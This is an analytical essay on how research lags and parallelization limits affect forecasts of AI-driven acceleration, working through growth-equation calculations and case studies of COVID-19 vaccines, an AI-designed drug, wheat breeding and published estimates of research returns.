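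Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, begins by distinguishing research from ordinary production. A company that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. But if two research teams do the same work, they produce the same idea twice, and the second copy is almost worthless.

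The standard growth equation allows for some duplicated work but still implies that, with enough researchers, technology could advance at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulation of the production line would help by letting the engineers test many changes at once.

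Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. The term covers any means of dividing research into parts, coordinating the work and combining the results. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on a single project. Effective research effort is then the smaller of two quantities:

effective effort = min(raw effort, effort that can be used at once)

Trammell thinks raw effort has usually been below the limit on usable effort, so historical data provide little evidence of where that limit is. Automation could make raw effort grow fast enough to reach it.

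The outcome then depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with raw effort, the limit never matters and the standard result holds. If it falls behind but still outpaces the technological frontier, progress explodes more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

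A simplified calculation with the growth equation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so raw effort is proportional to the level of software, A. Let usable effort be proportional to A^θ, where θ (theta) measures how quickly better software raises the limit. If θ is below 1 and the limit applies from the start, the growth equation becomes

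growth rate of A = constant · A^(θλ−β)

The table uses the averages from Chan and colleagues, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| θ | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 76% | 17 months |
| 0.85 | 88% | 35 months |
| 0.72 | 100% | Never |
| 0.5 | 124% | Never |

At θ = 0.72, usable effort rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A modest shortfall in parallelization technology can therefore double the time an acceleration takes, and a larger one can prevent it. Above 0.72, the equation still has a singularity despite the limit, whereas a fixed delay rules one out however strongly progress feeds back.

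Trammell gives two reasons why AI research cannot all happen at once. One is that experiments have what he calls serial depth, because many computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company do more training runs at the same time, but it needs better technology, such as faster chips, to shorten each run. The other is coordination, since researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and fit those results together.

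Trying every possible model at once is infeasible. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a 10-trillion-parameter model would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the structure needed to store them all.

Early experiments show limited gains from adding more AI agents. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks, with an average best score 21 percent higher on one of those three. On a research task using nanochat, a small language model, the extra agents brought no gain. Progress usually levelled off as the agents' sessions grew longer, even when they could communicate.

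Some of the waste comes from duplication. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes three agents trying to improve a program that reads XML, a common data format. All three independently added code for the same feature, and none improved the score. A supervising agent had proposed three different tasks, but the experimenters withheld its instructions to see what would happen. Better coordination can prevent this duplication, so these results do not show how many agents could eventually work together. They do suggest that copying an AI researcher is much easier than finding useful work for every copy.

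AI workers have some advantages over people in working together. New copies can start with the same knowledge as the rest of the team, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects automation to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together usefully. AI workers also presumably won't leave to start competing companies, as human researchers do.

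However, the similarity between copies of an AI model is a weakness because they tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Today's models vary much less in how they think than the members of a human team, but developers may eventually be able to train AI teams that vary more.

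Researchers have barely studied how these limits change. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. Experimenters could see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Keeping the time fixed would help separate the effect of crowding from the effect of new ideas getting harder to find.

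### The COVID-19 vaccines

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) argues that money can speed up a research project most when people can work on several sub-problems at once and tests give quick answers. Vaccines take more than ten years to develop on average, but the race for a COVID-19 vaccine that year showed how much time an extreme effort could save. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on January 11, 2020. On December 2, less than 11 months later, Britain authorized the first vaccine backed by results from a large trial.

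In June 2020, while the trials were still under way, Hanney and colleagues examined how COVID-19 vaccine developers were saving time. Developers saved some of this time by overlapping stages. The American company Inovio continued its animal studies during its first human trial. At Oxford, Sarah Gilbert's team obtained ethical approval for a human trial before it had finished testing the vaccine in animals, then discussed a combined phase II and III trial with regulators. Developers around the world were working on 78 vaccine candidates by April, so the effort did not depend on any one of them.

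Developers also took financial and safety risks that they would normally avoid. About 90 percent of vaccine candidates fail, so companies usually wait for the results of one stage before paying for the next. In 2020, governments and charities covered much of the cost of starting stages early. Moderna planned to start production before its trials ended, knowing that it might have to throw the vaccine away. It also began testing its vaccine in people two months after the sequence came out, and initially skipped one stage of animal testing.

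The vaccines also depended on years of earlier research. Inovio and the Oxford team had already worked on vaccines for MERS, a disease caused by a related virus. Oxford had developed a vaccine platform, a reusable carrier that scientists can adapt to a new virus. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body founded in 2017, had funded preparations for an unknown "Disease X". Another scientist, Jiang, had been trying to develop coronavirus vaccines since 2003. Measured from then, the lag from research to use was 17 years.

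The 11 months therefore measure how quickly developers could finish and test a vaccine once much of the science existed. Using AI to design the vaccine faster could have shortened this final stage only a little. Even if AI had eliminated the two months before Moderna's first human trial, an 11-month project would still have taken nine. AI might have saved much more time in the years before the pandemic, when scientists were developing the platforms.

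### Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug

AI sped up the early work on the drug rentosertib, but the clinical trials follow their usual course. Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills patients within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein and design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that going from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate took about 18 months. This usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

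Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after that point "you're moving with the speed of traffic". *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's plan for the remaining stages. Insilico dosed the first phase III patient on September 9, 2026. In the company's announcement that month, the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things went well.

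| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the drug | End of 2019 to about mid-2021 | 1.5 years |
| Further safety tests, phase I and II trials, and preparation for phase III | Mid-2021 to September 2026 | 5.2 years |
| Enrolling phase III patients | September 2026 to November 2028 (planned) | 2.2 years |
| Treating the last patients and analysing the results | November 2028 to December 2029 (planned) | 1.1 years |
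| Application and approval | December 2029 to September 2030 (planned) | 0.8 years |

On this schedule, the whole process takes just under 11 years. It would have taken about 12 to 14 years if the early work had lasted the usual three to five. AI may therefore have cut the early stage by half or more, but it shortened the total by only 12 to 25 percent.

Enrolling 320 patients at about 50 hospitals and clinics takes up more than half of the remaining time. More trial sites or a better way of finding patients could shorten this stage, since biology does not fix its length. The year of treatment is harder to cut. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that in an earlier trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, which is above the roughly 80 millilitres that doctors consider meaningful. But the disease gets worse over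 several years, and a 12-week result cannot show whether the benefit lasts for even one.

Rentosertib could still fail, and one drug cannot show whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often than others. A higher success rate might matter more than a faster start. If twice as many candidates worked, the same research budget would produce twice as many treatments, even if each took as long to develop as before. In a feedback loop, this would raise the return to research without shortening the lag.

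### Faster crop breeding

Plant breeders have shortened even the biological delays in their research. Norman Borlaug grew two generations of wheat a year by moving seed between sites. Breeders can now grow up to six generations of spring wheat a year by keeping the plants under lamps for about 22 hours a day.

Suppose a breeder needs six generations to produce a uniform line, followed by four years of field trials. The process takes ten years at one generation a year, seven years at two generations a year, and five years at six. Speeding up the generations even further can save at most one more year, because the trials take the other four. Breeders need trials in several seasons to see how a variety copes with drought, heat and disease.

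Genomic selection lets breeders choose parent plants before field trials are complete. Breeders record the DNA and field performance of many plants, then fit a statistical model that links the two. The model can predict how well a seedling will perform from its DNA alone, so breeders can cross the most promising seedlings without waiting to measure their yields. AI may improve the predictions, but they become less accurate as new plants differ more from those in the original data, and breeders then have to collect new field data.

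Genomic selection shortens the breeding cycle more than it shortens the wait for higher farm yields, because breeders still have to test the finished variety and multiply its seed before farmers can grow it. An AI system that improved genomic selection's predictions would have the same effect. Breeding could therefore speed up considerably before farm productivity changed much.

### Approval, adoption and queues

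How long approval takes depends partly on how much risk people will accept. Hanney and colleagues cite evidence that HIV drugs were developed unusually quickly because American regulators let companies apply before completing large trials. AI could prepare an application in hours, but it could not supply the evidence from patients that large trials provide. Regulators would have to decide whether an AI model's predictions could replace some of that evidence, and they would need past trials to check how reliable the predictions were.

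Adoption may be easier to speed up where it depends on expertise. Hybrid corn, for example, might have spread faster if AI had helped breeders develop suitable seed for every region at once. A shortage of therapists caused the long wait for cognitive behavioural therapy in Britain. An AI system that gave the therapy might avoid that shortage, but it would be a new treatment and would need its own trials. Physical products have further delays. Chan and colleagues note that someone has to make and distribute a vaccine and then give it to people one by one.

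Faster research could even lengthen some lags by adding to the queues for funding and ethical approval. COVID-19 vaccines went to the front of these queues, when lockdowns had stopped much other research. Governments could not give that priority to every new drug. *SplatLab* raises a similar concern that AI could produce more scientific papers than human reviewers can handle.

If a regulator can review 50 drugs a year and AI raises the number of applications from 50 to 60 a year, the queue grows by 10 drugs each year. After ten years, 100 drugs are waiting, and a company that applies then will wait two years before its review begins.

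## How lags affect estimates of the strength of the loop

Whether a feedback loop amplifies improvements depends on the return to research, λ/β in the growth equation. Nobody can observe this number directly, so forecasters estimate it from past growth, usually by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort over the same years. If technology grew 1 percent a year while effort grew 4 percent, the estimated return is 0.25.

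The method follows from the same equation. For technology to grow at a constant rate, rising effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas:

λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of technology

The return λ/β is therefore the growth rate of technology divided by that of effort.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) provides the best-known estimates of this kind. Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with progress in various industries, products and firms, and found that effort was rising while progress per researcher fell sharply. By 2020, keeping the density of computer chips doubling at the pace of Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

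*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a central estimate of about 0.32 for the return in the American economy as a whole, assuming that λ is 1. The paper also shows that dividing productivity growth by growth in research effort gives a similar answer. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew 1.41 percent a year and research effort grew 5.15 percent, a ratio of 0.27.

Erdil and colleagues consider the ratio good enough for a rough estimate, but they also describe more demanding statistical methods. Fitting a version of the growth equation with random shocks to the same American data gave them a return of about 0.25. They could not estimate λ and β separately because effort and productivity had risen so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974. The 66 years of data provided about as much information for separating the two exponents as three independent observations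 would.

The fit also gave only weak evidence that research effort affected productivity at all. In 6 of 100 simulated repetitions, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slowed progress. These two national series add little to the good reasons economists already have for thinking that research drives productivity, such as the histories of hybrid corn and herbicide-tolerant soybeans.

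Erdil and colleagues' equation has no research lag, and data as smooth as these could hardly reveal one.

### When a lag changes the answer

If effort has always grown 5 percent a year, it also grew 5 percent a year a decade ago, so the ratio is the same at any lag. Depreciation doesn't change the ratio either, because a knowledge stock eventually grows at the same rate as the spending that adds to it.

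A lag distorts the estimated return when the growth rate of research effort changes. Suppose that technology depends on research effort three years earlier, with a true return of 1.2, and that effort grew 40 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2026, with all rates compounding continuously. Technology then grows 1.2 × 40 = 48 percent in 2026. A forecaster who compares growth in the same year estimates a return of 48/70, or 0.69, and wrongly concludes that a fully automated loop would fade out, when it would actually amplify improvements.

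The error reverses if growth in effort is slowing. Suppose it fell from 70 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2026, and the true return is 0.8. Technology growth in 2026 is 0.8 times the 2023 growth in effort, or 56 percent, so the same-year estimate of the return is 56/40, or 1.4. A forecaster using that estimate would expect self-sustaining acceleration, when the loop would actually fade out.

In both cases,

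estimated return = true return × (effort growth T years ago / effort growth now)

where T is the lag. The remedy is to compare technology with the effort that produced it, but this requires an estimate of the lag. Truncation bias in farm studies usually raises the estimated return, whereas same-year data can push it either way.

The growth equation has a delay of its own, even without a research lag. When effort starts to grow faster, the growth rate of technology does not jump to its new level. It climbs there gradually, over a period of roughly

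1 / (β × growth rate of technology)

For the American economy, with β at 3.1 and productivity growth at 1.41 percent, this is about 23 years. For AI, with β near 1 and software efficiency tripling every year, it is about 11 months.

The next table combines this gradual adjustment with a research lag. In this example, λ and β are both 1, so the true return is 1. Effort triples every year for a long time, then starts to grow ninefold a year, which doubles its continuously compounded growth rate.

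| Time since effort sped up | Estimated return, no research lag | Estimated return, six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Just after | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 months | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 12 months | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 18 months | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 24 months | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The estimates are worst just after research effort starts growing faster, which is when people most want to know whether a loop has begun to amplify itself. The error shrinks only if effort settles into a new steady growth rate. If the growth rate keeps rising, the same-year ratio stays too low.

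Erdil and colleagues identify one case in which the ratio works without steady growth. If effort keeps rising and λ is large, recent effort accounts for most of the progress, so older effort hardly affects the result. If λ is small, the ratio can be misleading.

### The dispute over research productivity

Alston and Pardey agree with Bloom and colleagues that progress per unit of research has fallen greatly. By Alston and Pardey's measure, American productivity growth per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005. Bloom and colleagues found a 42-fold fall between the 1930s and the 2000s. The two groups disagree about whether this means that researchers have become less productive.

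Suppose that a 1 percent larger knowledge stock raises farm productivity by 0.3 percent, and that research spending grows 4 percent a year. Productivity then grows about 1.2 percent a year. Spending doubles every 18 years, so productivity growth per dollar halves every 18 years. But each dollar still adds as much to the knowledge stock as before. Alston and Pardey judge researchers by that contribution, so by their measure researchers have not become less productive.

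Depreciation widens the gap between the two measures. With constant spending, productivity growth per researcher eventually falls to zero, even if maintenance research is keeping yields from dropping.

Alston and Pardey also look at how many new varieties wheat breeders produce. American farmers began growing about 8 new varieties a year in the mid-1950s and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of wheat-breeding scientists has stayed at around 200 since 1970. The knowledge stock for wheat breeding, calculated with a lag curve that peaks at year 12, rose from about $22 million in 1970 to $106 million in 2017. The number of new varieties per dollar of this stock fell until the early 1990s, levelled off, and rose after about 2000.

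The wheat figures also show how large the same-year error can be when spending growth slows. Annual spending on wheat breeding rose from just under $100 million in the early 1970s to about $135 million in the late 2010s, or roughly 0.7 percent a year after inflation. The knowledge stock grew about 3.4 percent a year because it still reflected the faster budget growth of earlier decades. If wheat yields grew at their average rate for the past century, about 1 percent a year, dividing yield growth by spending growth gives a return of about 1.5, while dividing it by knowledge stock growth gives about 0.3. These estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, though both are rough because yields depend on more than breeding.

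Bloom and colleagues still have a strong case, because a lag cannot explain most of the decline they found. If research effort grew about 5 percent a year throughout, effort 20 years earlier was lower by a factor of about 2.7 at both the start and the end of the period, so using the earlier figures would not change the percentage decline. For agriculture, they also compared research effort with average productivity growth over the next five years, which allows for a short lag. According to the blog Nintil, which cites a 2020 follow-up study that used the same method, the pattern also appears outside the United States.

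Counting varieties does not settle the question either. Wheat yields have risen by roughly the same amount each year, so their percentage growth has slowed even as breeders released more varieties. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. They acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Alston and Pardey say they would object much less to that title.

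The strength of a feedback loop depends on percentage growth, and the two sides have similar estimates of the return in those terms. Bloom and colleagues estimate 0.32 for the whole economy, and most of the lag models that Alston and Pardey report for farming give between 0.2 and 0.3, so both estimates are far below 1.

### A calibration for AI

Cunningham and colleagues use the ratio of growth rates to estimate how strong the AI loop is. They write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three elasticities, or percentage responses:

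return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

The left-hand side is the loop gain.

They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. They measure growth in effort as the average growth in staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, weighted by each input's share of research spending.

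Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which makes the third term 6.5 (4.5 divided by the natural log of 2). With a return of 1, the loop therefore reaches the threshold if each point raises research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

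Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. If that gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, the observed figure is about 9 percent per point. These numbers imply a loop gain of about 0.56.

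Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the gain even lower. But they expect each point to add more as AI improves, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the latest one. An adoption lag would also lead to an underestimate. If engineers need months to learn how to use a new model well, an early survey misses part of the benefit.

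The estimated return of 1 is uncertain because the ratio of growth rates equals the return only if growth is steady. Cunningham and colleagues consider steady growth a reasonable approximation for the past, because algorithmic progress has been smooth, but they do not expect it to hold if AI greatly speeds up research. They leave measuring returns when growth is not steady to future work.

The two growth rates also come from different periods. The threefold rise in efficiency was estimated from language models released between 2012 and 2023, while most of the effort figures start in 2022 or later. Because research takes time to improve efficiency, effort should be measured over an earlier period than efficiency, not a later one. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown rapidly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so effort may have grown more slowly before then. If the effort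 behind the earlier progress grew by less than about 86 percent a year, the return would be above 1.78, and the loop would pass the threshold even at 9 percent per point.

Uncertainty about algorithmic progress matters at least as much. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. Combined with a threefold rise in effort, this would raise the return to 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent per point, below the observed 9 percent.

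### The hundredfold rise in coding inference

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues say this implies much faster growth in research effort, but they still assume that effort triples each year. They do so partly because they don't know how much of research spending goes to running AI, and partly because their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024. The second reason is a good one, because including the jump would mean dividing old progress by new effort, which would make the return to research effort look too low.

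The size of the underestimate depends on the starting point. Suppose that running AI coders rose from 0.1 to 10 percent of all research spending, and that this money was added to other research spending. After six months, effort would be about 11 percent higher than otherwise. At that pace, it would grow about 3.7-fold a year instead of threefold. If the extra research had not yet produced better algorithms, the same-year return would fall from 1 to 0.84, and the threshold would appear to rise from 15 to 18 percent per point.

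If OpenAI instead moved the computing power from experiments to coding, the weighted average would show no extra growth in effort, because the loss of experiments would offset the gain in coding. A 100-fold rise in a small share therefore does not imply a large bias. The bias would be much larger if total effort had sped up as sharply as in the earlier table, where, with a six-month lag, the same-year ratio stayed at half the true return for the first six months.

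The weighted average counts how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers, but not how much better those AI researchers have become. If better models have already added a lot of effort, true effort has grown faster than the average shows, so this omission has the opposite effect and makes the estimated return too high. A forecaster would need to correct for this as well as for the lag.

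### Separate returns for capability and efficiency

A single estimate of the return to research may also obscure differences between kinds of progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration needs a return above 1 for both. The tasks that still need people delay the rest of the research if only efficiency improves fast enough, while companies have to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks if only capability does.

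Tadepalli estimates both returns by dividing a growth rate by the growth rate of research staff, which is 0.86 a year continuously compounded, or about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency grows at 0.92 a year, so its return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Estimating the return for capability takes an extra step because no one has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses time horizons, the length of task that AI completes with a 50 percent success rate, and estimates what share of research work consists of longer tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that came from more computing power, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45. When the inputs vary over plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations.

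Both estimates assume steady growth, so a lag affects both. The capability return is based on time horizons that have doubled every 131 days since 2023. With the slower trend for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every 196 days, it would still be about 2.3, well above 1. The efficiency return could fall below 1 with a smaller error. Tadepalli's range for the growth of research staff is 0.64 to 1.15. With efficiency growth unchanged, the return would be 1.44 for the slowest staff growth and 0.80 for the fastest.

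Even the choice of which inputs to count can decide the result. Tadepalli counts only staff, while Cunningham and colleagues include computing power and assume that effort triples each year. Using their figure would lower Tadepalli's efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.84. Erdil and colleagues warn about this problem for every field they study, and note that with software it is easy to overlook the growing computing power that researchers use for experiments.

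Tadepalli acknowledges that the growth rates cover different periods. The main estimate of efficiency growth covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures mostly start in late 2022. Because the staff figures start earlier, the comparison partly allows for a lag, though unintentionally. The main estimate alone gives a return of 1.36. Tadepalli combines it with three others based on models from 2023 or earlier, which lowers the result to 1.07 and includes progress that came before much of the hiring.

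The right lag may also differ between the two returns, since a longer time horizon is more likely to require a new training run than a gain in efficiency is. Dividing both by staff growth in the same years ignores this difference.

Forecasters need more than better data on effort. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, while learning the growth of research staff would remove 11 percent. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish both kinds of data, including training computation for recent models and spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. To correct for the lag, forecasters would also need to know when work on each important method began and when a company first used it in a major model.

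## What economic forecasts assume about lags, and what longer lags would change

Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy must connect AI research with productivity on farms, in factories and in hospitals. They usually use the growth equation, in which research raises technology immediately. How much the missing lag matters depends on where in the process it belongs.

### Lags inside and outside the loop

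A lag is inside the feedback loop if the next round of AI research has to wait for it, as researchers wait for a training run. It is outside the loop if only the rest of the economy waits. For example, in a software loop with a gain of 2 and a lag of six months, a lead grows by 139 percent a year. If hospitals take ten years to adopt each improvement, patients benefit later, but the lead grows just as fast. If AI researchers also had to wait those ten years, the lead would grow by only 6.6 percent a year.

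With a long lag outside the loop, AI can advance quickly while measured productivity barely grows. In this example, hospital statistics for 2036 would reflect the AI of 2026. Weak productivity growth is therefore poor evidence that AI progress is slow.

Slow adoption by customers is a lag outside the feedback loop, but it can slow the loop because AI companies need revenue or investment to buy chips. Investors can remove this delay for as long as they are willing to pay for the chips before the sales arrive.

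### Feedback through the whole economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both kinds of feedback. It treats research as a network of sectors. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, who can then improve software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and computing power.

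Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which the same economists wrote for a wider audience, explains that this requires every dollar the economy spends on running AI to eventually bring in more than a dollar of output. Whether it does depends on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the share of tasks AI performs.

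If AI performs the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold is only 13 percent. Automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate.

A simplified version of the loop shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose AI does a share f of the work in every sector, so that 1 percent more AI labour raises the effective workforce by f percent. The table shows how much AI labour would eventually grow if the effective workforce were 1 percent larger. The lags are illustrative assumptions.

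| What improves | Resulting rise in AI labour | Assumed lag |
|---|---|---|
| Production, which pays for more chips | 1% | 1 year |
| General technology, which raises output | 0.5% | 17 years |
| Computer hardware | 5% | 5 years |
| AI software | 1% | 6 months |

The figure for general technology starts from Bloom and colleagues' return of 0.32 and is higher because extra output is also used to buy more machines. The hardware figure is based on decades in which chip density grew about 35 percent a year while research effort grew about 7 percent. The software figure is the return of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use.

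The four responses add up to 7.5 percent, so the loop gain is 7.5 × f. It passes 1 when f is a little over 13 percent, close to the published threshold. But the sketch is much cruder than the real model. In the sketch, automating a task in hardware research is five times as powerful as automating one in ordinary production, while Davidson and colleagues find a ratio of about ten.

Their explosion condition correctly omits lags, since a delay does not change the threshold, but lags still determine how fast a loop above the threshold runs. If AI did 20 percent of all tasks, the gain in the sketch would be 1.5. With the lags in the table, a lead would then grow by about 10 percent a year and take seven years to double. Halving the hardware lag would raise this growth to about 18 percent, but removing the 17-year lag in general research would raise it only to 12.5 percent, because only a small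 part of the gain passes through general research.

Davidson and colleagues also run a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. They call the calibration back-of-the-envelope and mention no research or adoption lag when describing it. A minimum delay on every route through the loop would rule out the singularity but still allow very fast growth. In the sketch, the same mix of automation gives a gain of about 1.3, and with the table's lags a lead would grow by about 24 percent a year.

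Even without added lags, output may take many decades to diverge if the feedback loops are only slightly stronger than the threshold requires, as Davidson and colleagues note. A forecast that AI will soon do 13 percent of tasks therefore doesn't imply that growth will soon explode.

### Epoch AI's simulation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and higher output. An imaginary planner divides the economy's resources between consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital. Software and hardware efficiency both improve according to the growth equation, with current research spending in place of labour. The equation leaves out past spending, so the research lag is zero.

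*GATE* assumes that training is continuous and adds computing power to the largest training run a little at a time. Epoch AI argues that this assumption makes little difference over the long run, because computing power grows so fast that most of the total is always recent. The argument works well for the amount of training a model has had, but it is weaker for the feedback loop, because a new training method may have to wait months for the next run.

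Better chip designs take time to spread because they affect only new chips, and only about 30 percent of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If the number of chips stayed constant, replacing half of them would take about 2.3 years.

Expanding the chip supply quickly also raises the price. Epoch AI bases this assumption partly on the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to build a chip factory. The cost of adding chips, as a multiple of the value of the existing stock, is

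((a·x + 1)^χ − 1) / (χ·a)

where x is the yearly addition as a share of the stock, a sets how strongly costs rise, and χ (chi) is above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, for illustration, adding 10 percent costs about 10 percent more per chip than usual. Adding as many chips as already exist costs 2.3 times the usual price, and adding ten times as many costs 44 times the usual price. A high price discourages rapid growth, but it is not a lag. The planner can buy any number of chips immediately, whereas a real factory takes time to build at any price.

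Outside the loop, tasks become automatable as soon as the largest model has had enough training, with some allowance for running it longer on each task. The planner then automates them if the benefits exceed the costs. Displaced workers either move to other tasks immediately, with no retraining period, or leave the labour force for good.

*GATE* also leaves out the productivity gains that AI could bring by speeding up other research. In the model, AI can do a plant breeder's work more cheaply, but it never produces a better wheat variety that raises productivity. The model therefore does not include the lags that agricultural and health researchers have measured. Epoch AI acknowledges that leaving out the productivity gains may make its growth estimates too low.

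### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) does include AI's effect on research throughout the economy, and argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in ten years. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4 in the growth equation, based on estimates by Bloom and colleagues. With human research effort growing 4 percent a year, technology grows at a steady 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year.

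The calculation starts when AI systems together can match the research effort of all human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity. In their conservative scenario, total effort then grows fivefold a year for ten years. Better algorithms contribute a factor of 2.5 each year and more computing power a factor of 2. If A, the level of technology, is 1 at parity, the solution is

A(t)^2.4 = 1 + 0.0249 · (5^(0.75t) − 1)

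After ten years, effort is almost 10 million times its starting level and A is about 33. At its old growth rate of 1.25 percent a year, A would have taken about 280 years to reach that level.

MacAskill and Moorhouse report a higher figure, a roughly 50-fold rise equivalent to more than 300 years of progress. The difference probably comes from the step size in their calculation. Updating effort and technology only once a year, with effort raised first, gives a 49-fold rise. Both figures far exceed a century of progress.

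The equation has no lag. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that fixed lags of a few years would delay the century of progress but not cancel it. The next table tests this claim with much longer lags. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and assumes that each percentage gain in technology reaches productivity according to the lag distribution. To isolate the effect of the ten years after parity, it also assumes that technology growth returns to 1.25 percent a year after that decade.

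| Lag between technology and productivity | Productivity after 10 years (parity = 1) | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Fixed, 17 years | 1.13 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 26.4 |
| Farm gamma curve, average 27 years | 1.13 | 23.2 | 33.8 | 42.5 |
| Farm gamma curve compressed tenfold | 8.9 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 12.9 |

If parity came at the start of 2030, productivity would double in 2034 with no lag, in 2050 with the fixed lag and in 2053 with the farm curve. In 2040, productivity statistics for the second and third rows would look the same as in a world without AI, because the 13 percent rise in both comes from research that people did before parity.

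The fixed lag delays the whole surge by 17 years without changing its shape. The gamma curve both delays the surge and spreads it out, so productivity growth peaks at about 18 percent a year, compared with 65 percent with no lag. Still, the fastest decade, from 27 to 37 years after parity, contains about 127 years of ordinary progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that lags delay the surge without cancelling it therefore holds even when the lag averages 27 years.

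The last row covers the case where AI shortens every part of the lag to a tenth of its length. This is very optimistic for clinical and field trials but may be realistic for software, where the lags were already short.

The gamma result depends heavily on how the lag enters the calculation. Farm economists apply the weights to research spending rather than to finished technology. Applying them to research effort here, with effort growing 4 percent a year after the first decade, makes productivity double after about 13 years instead of 23. Research less than five years old has only 0.004 percent of the weight, but by year 12 AI is doing so much research that this recent work counts for more than everything people did before parity. Farm data cannot show whether this is realistic, because farm research never grew nearly this fast and the earliest weights are among the least certain.

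A lag inside the AI loop, by contrast, would slow the growth of research effort itself. If longer training runs and slower chip production meant that effort grew fivefold every two years rather than every year, technology would be 3.6 times its original level after ten years, instead of 33 times. That is still about 103 years of ordinary progress, but a slightly greater slowdown would bring it below a century.

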